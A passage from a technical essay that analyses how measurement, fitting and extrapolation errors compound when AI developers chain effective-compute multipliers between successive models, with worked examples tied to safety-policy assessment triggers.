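These mistakes also distort the curve of loss against compute, which is the one that matters for a multiplier. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in the smallest runs but made little difference in the largest. Without these corrections, small models look too weak, the curve is too steep and multipliers come out too low. Ignoring the last layer leaves out roughly 90 percent of the computation in the smallest models but only 10 percent in the larger ones, which makes the curve too flat and multipliers too high. In Porian and colleagues' experiments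 the two effects nearly cancelled, perhaps by chance, so the original loss curve almost matches the fully corrected one. A reference curve can thus look right despite containing two errors, and correcting only one of them would make it worse.

The corrected loss curve has an exponent of about 0.1, twice the value Kaplan and colleagues reported. The two exponents aren't strictly comparable because the older law has no irreducible loss term, but if they were, using 0.05 when the correct value is 0.1 would square every multiplier, turning a 4 into a 16.

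Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They attributed much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small scale of their runs. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they got biased exponents close to Kaplan's.

### Independent and shared errors

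Errors that are independent across links may partly cancel along a chain, while a shared error biases every link in the same direction. The same source of error can produce either kind, depending on how the developer sets up its comparisons.

| Source | Usual effect on k | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Either direction | Independent in the compared models; shared if it affects the reference curve |
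| Small test set | Either direction | Independent with a new test set for each link; shared with a fixed one |
| Unfinished checkpoint | Too low if only the newer model is unfinished | Shared if the developer always tests new models partway through training |
| Poor tuning of reference runs | Too low if small runs suffer most | Shared |
| Fitting method | Either direction | Shared |
| Extrapolation from small runs | Either direction, growing with distance | Shared while the curve stays the same |

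A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so a second run with a new seed ends at a slightly different loss. Whether this difference counts as error in the compared models depends on the purpose. A lucky seed makes a model better, so a safety assessor should include its effect, but someone measuring progress in training methods should treat it as error. In the reference runs it is always error. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) that the runs behind the curves they studied each used a single seed, and that the usual fitting procedure ignores this randomness.

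A small test set can add a large error to a multiplier. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the tokens are independent, the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.025. With a reducible loss of 0.31 and a = 0.154, an error of that size can change a multiplier by about 65 percent. With a million tokens, the change is about 5 percent. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so the same precision requires more tokens than this, and Porian and colleagues used 160 million. Testing both models on the same text reduces the error, since a hard passage tends to raise both losses. However, adding the same amount to both losses has the same effect as setting E too low by that amount, so part of the error remains, and it matters more for stronger models.

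Unfinished checkpoints are a particular problem for rules that apply during training, as Anthropic's 4-fold trigger did. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Porian and colleagues found that this reduces the loss substantially and that the benefit grows with compute. A checkpoint from before that stage has a higher loss than a finished model with the same training compute, so its multiplier will be too low if the reference curve comes from finished runs.

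Bad tuning, like variation between random seeds, has to be treated differently in the new model and in the reference runs. If a developer tunes its new model badly, the model is weaker and its low effective compute is correct. Bad tuning in the reference runs distorts the curve and every multiplier the developer calculates from it.

The choice of fitting method can produce an error even with perfect data. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* examines a common method that fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute and takes its lowest point as the best model size. In simulations without noise, the method recovered accurate exponents but gave systematically wrong intercepts whenever the exponents for parameters and data differed. More runs would not remove this bias. Outsiders often can't check for such problems because most of the scaling-law papers that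 Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* left out details needed to reproduce the fits.

### Extrapolation from small runs

Reference runs are usually much smaller than frontier models because training a series of frontier-sized models with an old method would be very expensive. The developer therefore has to extend the curve beyond its data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that uncertainty about the exponent then grows with the logarithm of the distance.

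Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far apart curves that fit the data equally well can be when extrapolated. The standard fitting method starts from many different sets of constants, improves each one step by step and keeps the set that fits best, so it doesn't show how many others would have fit as well. On synthetic data, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the compute range of the data, these curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

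They then tested four sets of real training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3, and looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method. Again at 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread came from incomplete searching, since the standard method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. Searching from more starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

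These factors apply to a single model's position on the curve. A multiplier is the ratio of two positions, so some of the error can cancel. Suppose the only error is an exponent of 0.154 instead of the true 0.178. A model at 300 times the compute of the reference runs will appear to be at about 730 times, an error of a factor of 2.4. But if the older model is also far beyond the reference runs and the true multiplier between the two models is 4, the estimated multiplier is 5. The full error enters the multiplier only when the older model is within the range of the reference runs and the newer one is far outside it.

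Larger reference runs reduce the problem. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports that prediction errors and confidence intervals both shrank as the fits included more runs. It also uses runs held back from the fit to choose between formulas, and the formula with an irreducible error predicted them better. Porian and colleagues did a similar check by training one model with about three times the compute of their largest earlier runs. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend extrapolated from their tuned runs, while the curves from their other experiments extrapolated poorly. That is encouraging for carefully tuned runs, but extrapolating by a factor of three is a much weaker test than extrapolating by a factor of 300.

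A developer can also report a range of multipliers instead of a single number. The range usually comes from refitting the curve many times on random resamples of the runs, but *Fault-tolerant foundation models* warns that the range's width depends heavily on whether a resample includes the largest models. Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative searches all plausible constants and guarantees limits on what any near-best curve can predict. For a curve with three constants, such as the short law used here, each limit took less than a minute to compute. For the five-constant law with separate terms for parameters and data, they could not compute limits at the precision they needed within their computing budget.

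## How errors combine along a chain

Errors in single links do not always accumulate. If a developer scores every model once, on the same test set and the same curve, the product of the links equals the direct comparison, however long the chain is.

### When the middle scores cancel

Let s_i be the logarithm of model i's estimated effective compute. The link from one model to the next is then a difference between two scores, and a chain of n links adds up to

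(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_n − s_(n−1)) = s_n − s₀

The middle scores drop out, and so do any errors in them.

Suppose models A, B and C have losses of 2.30, 2.20 and 2.11, and the curve has an irreducible loss of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154. The effective-compute ratio is 3.20 for the link from A to B and 3.53 for the link from B to C, and their product is 11.3. If the developer misreads B's loss as 2.19, the first ratio rises to 3.64 and the second falls to 3.10, but their product is still 11.3.

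Only the errors in the first and last scores remain. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation u, the chain's error has standard deviation √2·u, however many links it has.

OpenAI's loss series is a real example, because it uses one dataset throughout. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An error of 0.01 in one model's loss therefore equals more than five months of progress at the old pace and about three weeks at the new one. Such an error distorts two links but leaves the total unchanged if it is in a middle model, while an error in the newest model changes the total by its full amount. The same applies to the loss series that Kaplan published for Anthropic's models, if Anthropic scored them all on one dataset.

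Comparing models on a common index works like comparing them on a common loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists one score per model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The uncertainty in the gap between two models comes from their two scores and doesn't depend on how many models were released in between.

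Cancellation makes the chain agree with the direct comparison, but both give the same wrong answer if the curve has the wrong exponent. A closure check, which compares the product of the links with a direct measurement of the same span, can't detect this shared error. *Multiple Link Forms* (2014), a text on linking different versions of a test, describes a similar check in which linking A to B to C and back to A should give zero shift, within statistical limits. When a developer has scored each model only once, on one curve, the loop closes by arithmetic, so the check can't detect any error without at least one new measurement.

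A chain does worse than a direct comparison only if something stops the middle scores from cancelling, and a change of curve can do this. If the developer refits its curve after the first link and gets an exponent of 0.178, with the same irreducible loss, the link from B to C becomes 2.98 and the chain gives 9.5. A direct comparison over the whole span gives 11.3 with the old curve and 8.1 with the new one, so the chain matches neither. Changing the test set or the baseline model can have the same effect.

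Measuring a middle model twice also breaks the cancellation. If the developer scores B when it is new and again as the baseline for C, the chain includes the difference between B's two scores, and a similar difference for each of the other middle models. Random differences partly cancel, but the differences all have the same sign if the developer scores new models before the end of training and old models in their finished form. If the last phase of training multiplies effective compute by 1.2, every link is too low by that factor, and a chain of five links is too low by a factor of about 2.5. Reusing the scores of the unfinished models would avoid most of this error, although those scores are worse measurements of the models.

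### Three growth laws

Let ε_i be the error in the logarithm of link i. The logarithm of the chained estimate is then wrong by the sum of these errors:

D = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_n

How fast D grows with the number of links depends on where the errors come from.

**With independent errors, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links.** If each of n links has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the variances sum to nσ², so the total error has standard deviation σ√n. Four times as many links only double the typical error, because errors that are too high partly cancel those that are too low.

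The error in the total follows a random walk. Each step starts where the previous one ended, and nothing pulls the total back towards the true value. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, used the same model to explain drift in the score scale of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Equating means converting scores on one version of a test to the scale of another, and each conversion is a link. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, point out that random variation in these links can cause substantial drift even when testing conditions are good. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, gives a recursive formula for the accumulated standard error that needs only summary statistics from past tests. An AI developer could keep a similar running total by storing an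 error estimate with each multiplier.

**The total error from a constant shared bias grows in proportion to n.** If each of the n links is wrong by the same amount b, the errors add up to D = nb. Such a bias has to come from treating the new model differently from the old one, as in the example with unfinished models, because an error added equally to every model's score drops out of each difference.

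A small bias that is masked by random errors in a short chain can dominate the total error in a long one. The accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated random error at about (σ/b)² links, where σ is the random error per link and b is the bias per link, both in log units. With a random error of 20 percent per link, this happens at the fourth link for a bias of 10 percent and at the fourteenth for a bias of 5 percent.

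**A shared error in the exponent grows with the total distance.** Using an exponent â instead of the true a multiplies the logarithm of every link by a/â, so the logarithm of the product is off by the same factor, however many links there are. If the true exponent is 0.178 and the developer uses 0.154, a true 100-fold increase comes out as about 205-fold. In a single link, this is an obvious error of a factor of two. Over ten equal links, each true multiplier of 1.58 comes out as 1.70, an error of only 7 percent that is easy to overlook, but the product is still about 205.

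### Errors that links partly share

Real links usually fall somewhere between full independence and a common bias. The general formula for the variance of D covers all these cases:

Var(D) = Σ σ_i² + 2 Σ ρ_ij σ_i σ_j

The second sum counts each pair of links once. Here σ_i is the standard deviation of link i's error, and ρ_ij is the correlation between the errors of links i and j, from −1 to 1. The formula is a case of the rule for correlated quantities in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

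The guide illustrates the rule with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each. A technician calibrates all of them against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in a row. The total is uncertain by 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten calibrated values. Treating the ten errors as independent would wrongly give 0.32 ohms. Similarly, if a developer uses the same scaling curve for every link, an error in that curve can affect every link.

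If all links have the same standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes

Var(D) = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ = 0, the combined error grows with the square root of n, and when ρ = 1, it grows in proportion to n. Any fixed correlation above zero also leads to nearly proportional growth in a long enough chain, because the number of pairs of links grows much faster than the number of links.

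The general formula also accounts for the cancellation on a common measure. A middle score that is too high raises the link before it and lowers the link after it, which gives neighbouring links a correlation of −0.5. Links further apart share no score and have a correlation of zero. The negative terms cancel every error except those in the first and last scores.

The table shows the typical error of a chain whose links each have a typical error of 20 percent. The typical error is one standard deviation of the logarithm, so a factor of 1.5 means about two-thirds of chained estimates lie between 1/1.5 and 1.5 times the true value.

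| Number of links | Each model scored once | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 38 |

A modest shared error is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3 between links. If each link has a shared error of about 10 percent and an independent error of about 16 percent, the two combine to 20 percent per link and give that correlation. After five links, the typical error is a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.5 if all the errors were independent. After twenty links, it is a factor of 8.3, compared with 2.3.

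The scatter between repeated measurements doesn't reveal the error that the links share. The JCGM guide suggests treating a common influence as a separate quantity with its own uncertainty. For a chain, this means changing the exponent by a plausible amount, recalculating every link and seeing how much the product changes. The developer should correct any bias of known size, and the guide advises against widening the stated uncertainty to cover it instead.

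### Five small steps and a 4-fold trigger

Suppose a developer trains five models after its last full assessment, each with 1.35 times the effective compute of the one before. The fifth has 1.35^5, or about 4.5, times the effective compute of the assessed model, which is enough to set off a 4-fold trigger. If the developer underestimates each ratio by 10 percent, it gets 1.215 at every step and an overall ratio of 1.215^5, or about 2.65, which is too low to set off the trigger.

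The delay also lasts longer than one model. At the seventh model, true growth is 8.2-fold and the chained estimate is 3.9-fold. The trigger does not fire until the eighth model, when true growth has reached 11-fold.

If every link in the chain is 2.3 percent too low, that is enough to miss the fifth model, so an error of 10 percent per link is more than enough. A single direct comparison would have to be 11 percent too low to miss it.

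Independent errors can also keep the estimate below the trigger, even if they are as likely to be high as low. With a typical error of 20 percent per link, the five-link estimate has a standard deviation of 0.41 in the natural logarithm. On that scale, the true value of 4.5 is only 0.12 above the trigger of 4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate falls below 4 about 39 percent of the time. Halving the error per link lowers this only to about 30 percent, because the true value is so close to the trigger.

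The estimates that don't trigger an assessment are also a biased sample. Among five-link chains that miss the 4.5-fold increase, the typical estimate is about 3.0. A developer looking only at models it decided not to assess would therefore tend to see comfortable margins that don't exist.

### Why the average is higher than the median

Multiplying noisy estimates produces a lopsided spread. If the true value is 4, an error of a factor of 1.5 can give an estimate of 6 or 2.67. These errors are equally large as factors, but the high estimate is 2 above the true value and the low one is only 1.33 below it, so their average is 4.33 rather than 4.

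If the error in the logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the median estimate is correct, but the average estimate is too high by a factor of e^(s²/2). For five independent links with errors of 20 percent, s² is 0.166 and the average is about 9 percent above the median. If the errors are fully shared, s is larger and the average is 52 percent above the median.

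If true growth is exactly 4-fold, the five-link estimates average about 4.35, but half of them are below 4, so a single estimate would miss a 4-fold trigger half the time. A developer that repeats a chain several times and takes the ordinary average of the estimates will tend to overstate growth. Averaging their logarithms avoids this.

Chained estimates can also be too low, even if a developer has adjusted its method so that each multiplier is correct on average. The product of independent links is then also correct on average, but after five links its median is about 8 percent too low, and 58 percent of estimates fall below the true value. A method can therefore be unbiased for the multiplier, though not for its logarithm, and still underestimate the increase more often than not.

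### Measuring some results again and not others

The analysis so far assumes that the error in each link does not depend on what the developer does after seeing the result. In practice, people tend to check results that look wrong. The calculations below show how that habit would affect a chain in theory, and are not measurements of any AI company's practice.

Suppose a developer measures the same five links of 1.35, with independent errors of 20 percent. It expects 1.35 for each link, remeasures any link that comes out more than 20 percent above that, and keeps only the new result. On average, it would remeasure fewer than one link per chain. But because this removes the largest overestimates and keeps every underestimate, the typical chain would come out about 20 percent low, at 3.6 instead of 4.5.

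Checking surprising results in both directions removes this bias only if the developer's expectations are right. Suppose the developer still expects links of 1.125, because progress used to be slower, and repeats any measurement that differs from this by more than 20 percent. It then repeats every reading above 1.35, the true value, and almost none below it. The typical five-link estimate is about 3.3, which is 27 percent too low. If progress speeds up so much that every reading is surprising, the developer repeats them all and the bias disappears. A moderate acceleration therefore biases the estimate more than a very large one, and is also harder to notice.

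A developer can also select results more directly by stopping once one falls below the trigger. In the five-link example, a single estimate of the 4.5-fold increase has a 39 percent chance of falling below the trigger of 4. If the developer repeats the whole chain after each result above 4, up to three attempts in all, and accepts the first result below 4, the chance of missing the increase rises to 77 percent, even if no measurement is falsified. Repeating the chain makes no difference if the error is fully shared, because every attempt gives the same result.

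Doctors face a similar problem with blood pressure, which varies from one reading to the next. *Simplified hypertension screening approaches with low misclassification and high efficiency* (Tang, Kou and colleagues, 2021) compared shortcuts with the standard method of averaging the second and third of three readings, using data from about 52,000 adults in the United States, Nepal and India. High blood pressure was defined as 140/90 or above. In the American data, using only the first reading missed 9.6 percent of people with high blood pressure and wrongly identified 4.3 percent of those without it. Taking a second reading whenever the first was at least 130/80 reduced these figures to 5.2 and 2.0 percent, and a third of people needed the second reading.

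Raising the cutoff for a second reading reduced false alarms but increased missed cases. At a cutoff of 140/90, only people who tested positive get a second reading, so it can clear them but can't catch anyone the first reading missed. Most of the people the shortcuts misclassified were close to the diagnostic threshold. Part of the effect in these data comes from first readings being higher on average than later ones, which need not be true of AI models. But rechecking only positives would increase missed cases even without that difference.

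Results that people pick because they are high also tend to be lower the second time, an effect known as regression towards the mean. *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification* reports that, in a survey from Bangladesh, more than one in five people whose first reading was above 140/90 averaged below that level on their later readings. The drop was concentrated among people near the boundary and, according to the study, should not be treated as proof that the first reading was a mistake. Likewise, if a multiplier of 4.2 comes out as 3.8 on a second attempt, that does not prove the first estimate was wrong. One-sided checking is also common in ordinary practice. *Current practice of usual clinic blood pressure measurement* found that British clinics were more likely to take a second reading if the first was high, as national guidelines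 recommend.

In drug manufacturing, "testing into compliance" means testing a batch repeatedly until one sample meets the specification, then accepting the batch on that single result, according to the trade publication BioPharm International. A 1993 US court decision against Barr Laboratories requires companies to investigate a failed result before they retest, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how to conduct these investigations in 2006. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) reports that the guidance was partly aimed at ending testing into compliance. The current version is the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022).

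An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and discard a multiplier only after finding a specific fault in the measurement, such as a corrupted test set. It could also decide on the number of measurements before seeing any result. If it always measures the five-link chain three times and averages the logarithms, it misses the 4.5-fold increase 31 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent if it measures up to three times and stops at the first result below 4.

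## Why a multiplier depends on scale and on the reference model

A chain of multipliers can accumulate error even if every measurement is exact. The gain from a better training method often changes with the amount of compute, so a multiplier measured on a small model may not apply to a large one. The gain also depends on which older method is used as the reference.

### The gain as a function of compute

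Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the compute-equivalent gain, gave each technique a single number or range. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the gain as a function of the old method's compute. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same level, where f(C) is the gain. For example, a gain of 10 at C = 10^24 means that the new method needs only 10^23 FLOP.

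Now suppose that a third method improves on the second, with gain function g. The total gain of the third method over the first takes three steps to find:

1. Start with C FLOP on the first method. The second method needs C/f(C).
2. Evaluate g at C/f(C), because g takes the second method's compute as its input. The third method needs C/f(C) divided by g(C/f(C)).
3. Divide C by the result of step 2.

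total gain = f(C) × g(C/f(C))

Multiplying f(C) by g(C) evaluates the second improvement at more compute than the second method needs. Suppose f is 10 at C = 10^24 FLOP, and g(C) = (C/10^20)^0.2. The second improvement then gives no gain at 10^20 FLOP, and its multiplier grows by 58 percent with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute at which the developer evaluates g | Value of g | Total gain |
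|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (correct) | 4.0 | 40 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 | 63 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1 | 10 |

The mistake in the last row is probably the more common, since developers test new methods on small models first. If g were constant, all three rows would match and ordinary multiplication would work.

A chain of models can produce the same error. Suppose a developer trains model 0 with an old method and 10^20 FLOP. It then switches to a new method whose gain over the old one is g, and trains model 1 with 10^21 FLOP and model 2 with 10^24. The old method would need 1.78 × 10^21 FLOP to match model 1, which is 17.8 times the compute of model 0, so the first link is 17.8. Models 1 and 2 share a method, so the second link is the ratio of their FLOP, 1,000, and the chain gives 17,800. But to match model 2, the old method would need 10^25 FLOP, or 100,000 times the compute of model 0.

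The chained estimate is too low by a factor of 5.6, although both links are exact. It includes the new method's gain as 1.78, the value at model 1's scale, but the gain grows to 10 by model 2's scale. If the gain shrank with scale, the chained estimate would be too high. Using the old method's curve as the reference for both links removes the discrepancy, but the developer would need to know how the old method would perform at 10^25 FLOP.

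### How gains change with scale

The best-studied case is the change from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all current language models are based on it. It processes all the tokens in a passage at once.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer, reversing four later changes to approximate the 2017 design. For each architecture, they searched for the best learning rate at several sizes and fitted a rule to set it for the rest. They then took the lowest loss at each level of compute above 10^16 FLOP, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law.

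The scaling exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

A gain function follows directly from two such curves. If the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−a) and the new method's as C^(−b), setting the two losses equal gives

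f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, the gain grows as the 0.28th power of the LSTM's compute. It grows as the 0.39th power of the Transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The table applies the fitted curves at larger scales. Every row below the first is an extrapolation, and the exponents are rounded, so the values are rough.

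| Transformer's training compute | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 15 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 90 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 540 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 19,000 |

Some gain functions are not power laws. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the gain from dividing compute between parameters and data according to the Chinchilla law instead of Kaplan and colleagues' older one. By their formula, the gain is about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, falls almost to 1 around 10^19 and rises again to about 7 at 10^23. A developer that tested the change at 10^19 FLOP would have seen almost no benefit. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues also calculated a gain that varies with scale, from 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM.

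Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with ten alternatives. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training as the fastest alternatives for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much for models with 1.2 billion. A developer that adopted five such improvements in succession and multiplied their small-scale gains would claim a total gain of 5.4 times. If each improvement gave a gain of only 1.1 times at full scale, the true total would be 1.6 times.

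Wen and colleagues also found that many reported twofold speedups came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used training recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. A badly tuned baseline is therefore a second reason, separate from scale, to distrust a multiplier from a small test.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. The paper tests several of them in versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps.

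| Change to the baseline model | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes simplify the attention mechanism, which a Transformer uses to relate tokens to each other. They made the smaller model less efficient but did little harm to the larger one, which is consistent with a compute-dependent improvement. But the gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-independent, shrank noticeably when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Some of the larger model's results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention ended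 with a lower loss than the baseline, which by Sanderson and colleagues' definition should mean a gain of at least 1, but its reported gain is below 1.

### What happens to an old reference model

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that all use the same method and differ only in training compute, which grows exponentially. The method includes a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of the network's many sub-networks for each token. They estimate that this design halves the compute needed at any scale, compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

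The gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, or 4.3-fold over three years, while their gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct. But anyone who took the 63 percent as the pace of research would conclude that the developer kept finding better methods, when it had found none since the start of the series.

Using an old reference model also changes the size of every multiplier between two later models. With the exponents above, the multiplier in LSTM terms equals the multiplier in Transformer terms raised to the power 0.093/0.067 (about 1.39). A wrong exponent would change the multiplier in the same way, but both exponents here are correct. They belong to different reference methods and give answers in different units.

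A safety rule might require a new assessment whenever effective compute rises 4-fold. If a developer keeps its Transformer method and uses 4 times the FLOP, effective compute rises 4-fold against a Transformer reference but 6.9-fold against an LSTM. With the LSTM reference, 2.7 times the FLOP would be enough to trigger an assessment, and a 100-fold increase in FLOP would count as a 600-fold increase in effective compute. An old reference with a flat scaling curve therefore leads to more frequent assessments, which is the safer error, but the threshold doesn't mean much unless the policy also names the reference.

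Old references also cause two practical problems. Nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a frontier model, so the developer has to extend its scaling curve much further than a Transformer's. The old method may also stop improving before it reaches the new model's performance, in which case no amount of compute would let it match the new model and the gain is undefined.

A more recent reference is easier to measure, but it goes out of date in the same way as soon as a developer adopts a new method with a steeper curve. Moving the reference forward, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, keeps it recent but changes the units.

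The multiplier also depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare methods. Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition at AlexNet's level of accuracy. The table, from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), shows how long it took to halve the compute needed to reach different levels of accuracy, measured here as the share of images a model labels correctly with its first guess.

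| Accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The first row corresponds to a roughly threefold improvement a year and the last to an improvement of about 250,000-fold, which can't be a realistic rate for the whole field. Language models show a milder version of the same effect. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, they found that the compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's performance and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's, though both models date from 2019.

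### How far an extrapolated gain can move

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training methods became 3,360 times more efficient from the LSTMs of the early 2010s to 2023. The first version of their paper, from 2025, put the figure at 6,930. Most of the total comes from extrapolation. Their largest Transformers took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, according to the 6ND approximation. The trend they use puts a 2023 model at around 10^22 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much.

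The fits look precise, with 95 percent intervals on the exponents no wider than ±0.001. But the researchers expect tuning, the choice of data and the irreducible loss to cause larger errors than noise in the fit. They therefore tested what happens if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller, a change of only about 0.0065. The effect depends on which part of the curve stays fixed.

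| What stays fixed | Lowest total gain | Highest total gain |
|---|---|---|
| The measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient of the power law | 17 | 2.16 million |

Changing the exponent tilts the curve around a fixed point, and the error grows with the distance from that point. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^25.6 FLOP to match the 2023 model, which is 9.6 orders of magnitude above the fixed point at 10^16 FLOP. Lowering the LSTM exponent from 0.067 to 0.0605 stretches this distance by about 11 percent, or one order of magnitude, so the total rises roughly tenfold. If the coefficient is held fixed instead, the curve tilts around 1 FLOP. The distance is then 25.6 orders of magnitude, and the same change in the exponent adds almost three.

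The first row of the table is the fairer test because it keeps the curve on the measured losses. If the coefficient stays fixed, a new exponent also changes the predicted losses at 10^16 FLOP, so they no longer match the researchers' measurements there. A developer that varies the exponent of its own reference curve should also keep the curve on the measured losses. Even then, with an error of this size, the true total could be anywhere from about a seventh of the estimate to about ten times the estimate.

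Much of this error cancels in a multiplier between two recent models. If the LSTM exponent were 0.0605, a 4-fold increase in Transformer compute would be equivalent to an 8.4-fold increase in LSTM compute instead of a 6.9-fold increase.

### Whether separate gains multiply

Developers often know the effect of individual changes better than the effect of a whole new method. They may find that a new optimizer saves 20 percent of the compute and a new architecture saves 30 percent, then combine the two figures. Gundlach and colleagues tested this practice with what amounts to a closure check. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, measured how much each removal reduced efficiency, and compared the product of these effects with the gain from all the changes together.

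| Span | Product of separate gains | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retro Transformer to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |

The product is too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both rows. The second span includes the first, so almost all of the mismatch comes from the four changes made after 2017. The researchers compare it to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in a Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

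The estimated total gain from several changes depends on whether each is measured by removing it from the finished model or adding it to the old one. Suppose two changes each give a gain of 1.1 alone but a gain of 2 together. Removing either one from the finished model reduces the gain from 2 to 1.1, so each appears to be worth 1.82, and their product is 3.3, which is too high. Adding each one to the old model gives 1.1 twice, and the product is 1.21, which is too low. If the two changes had largely overlapping effects instead, removal would give an underestimate and addition an overestimate.

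Sanderson and colleagues added changes to a baseline instead of removing them, and the product of their separate gains is much closer to the measured combined gain. For the smaller model, the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) multiply to 3.65, compared with a measured 3.48. For the larger model, they multiply to 1.92, compared with a measured 1.80. This is an easier test of whether gains multiply, because they tested fewer changes and FlashAttention barely affects the number of FLOP.

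The size of the mismatch in the MIT experiment also depends on how the combined gain is calculated. Comparing fitted scaling curves gives 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the 3.55 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The experiment is good evidence that separate gains may not multiply, but it doesn't establish a correction factor that others could use.

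This problem arises when a developer estimates a link in the chain from a list of separate improvements instead of comparing the finished models. Measuring all the finished models against the same reference avoids it.

### The 22,000-fold estimate and selection bias

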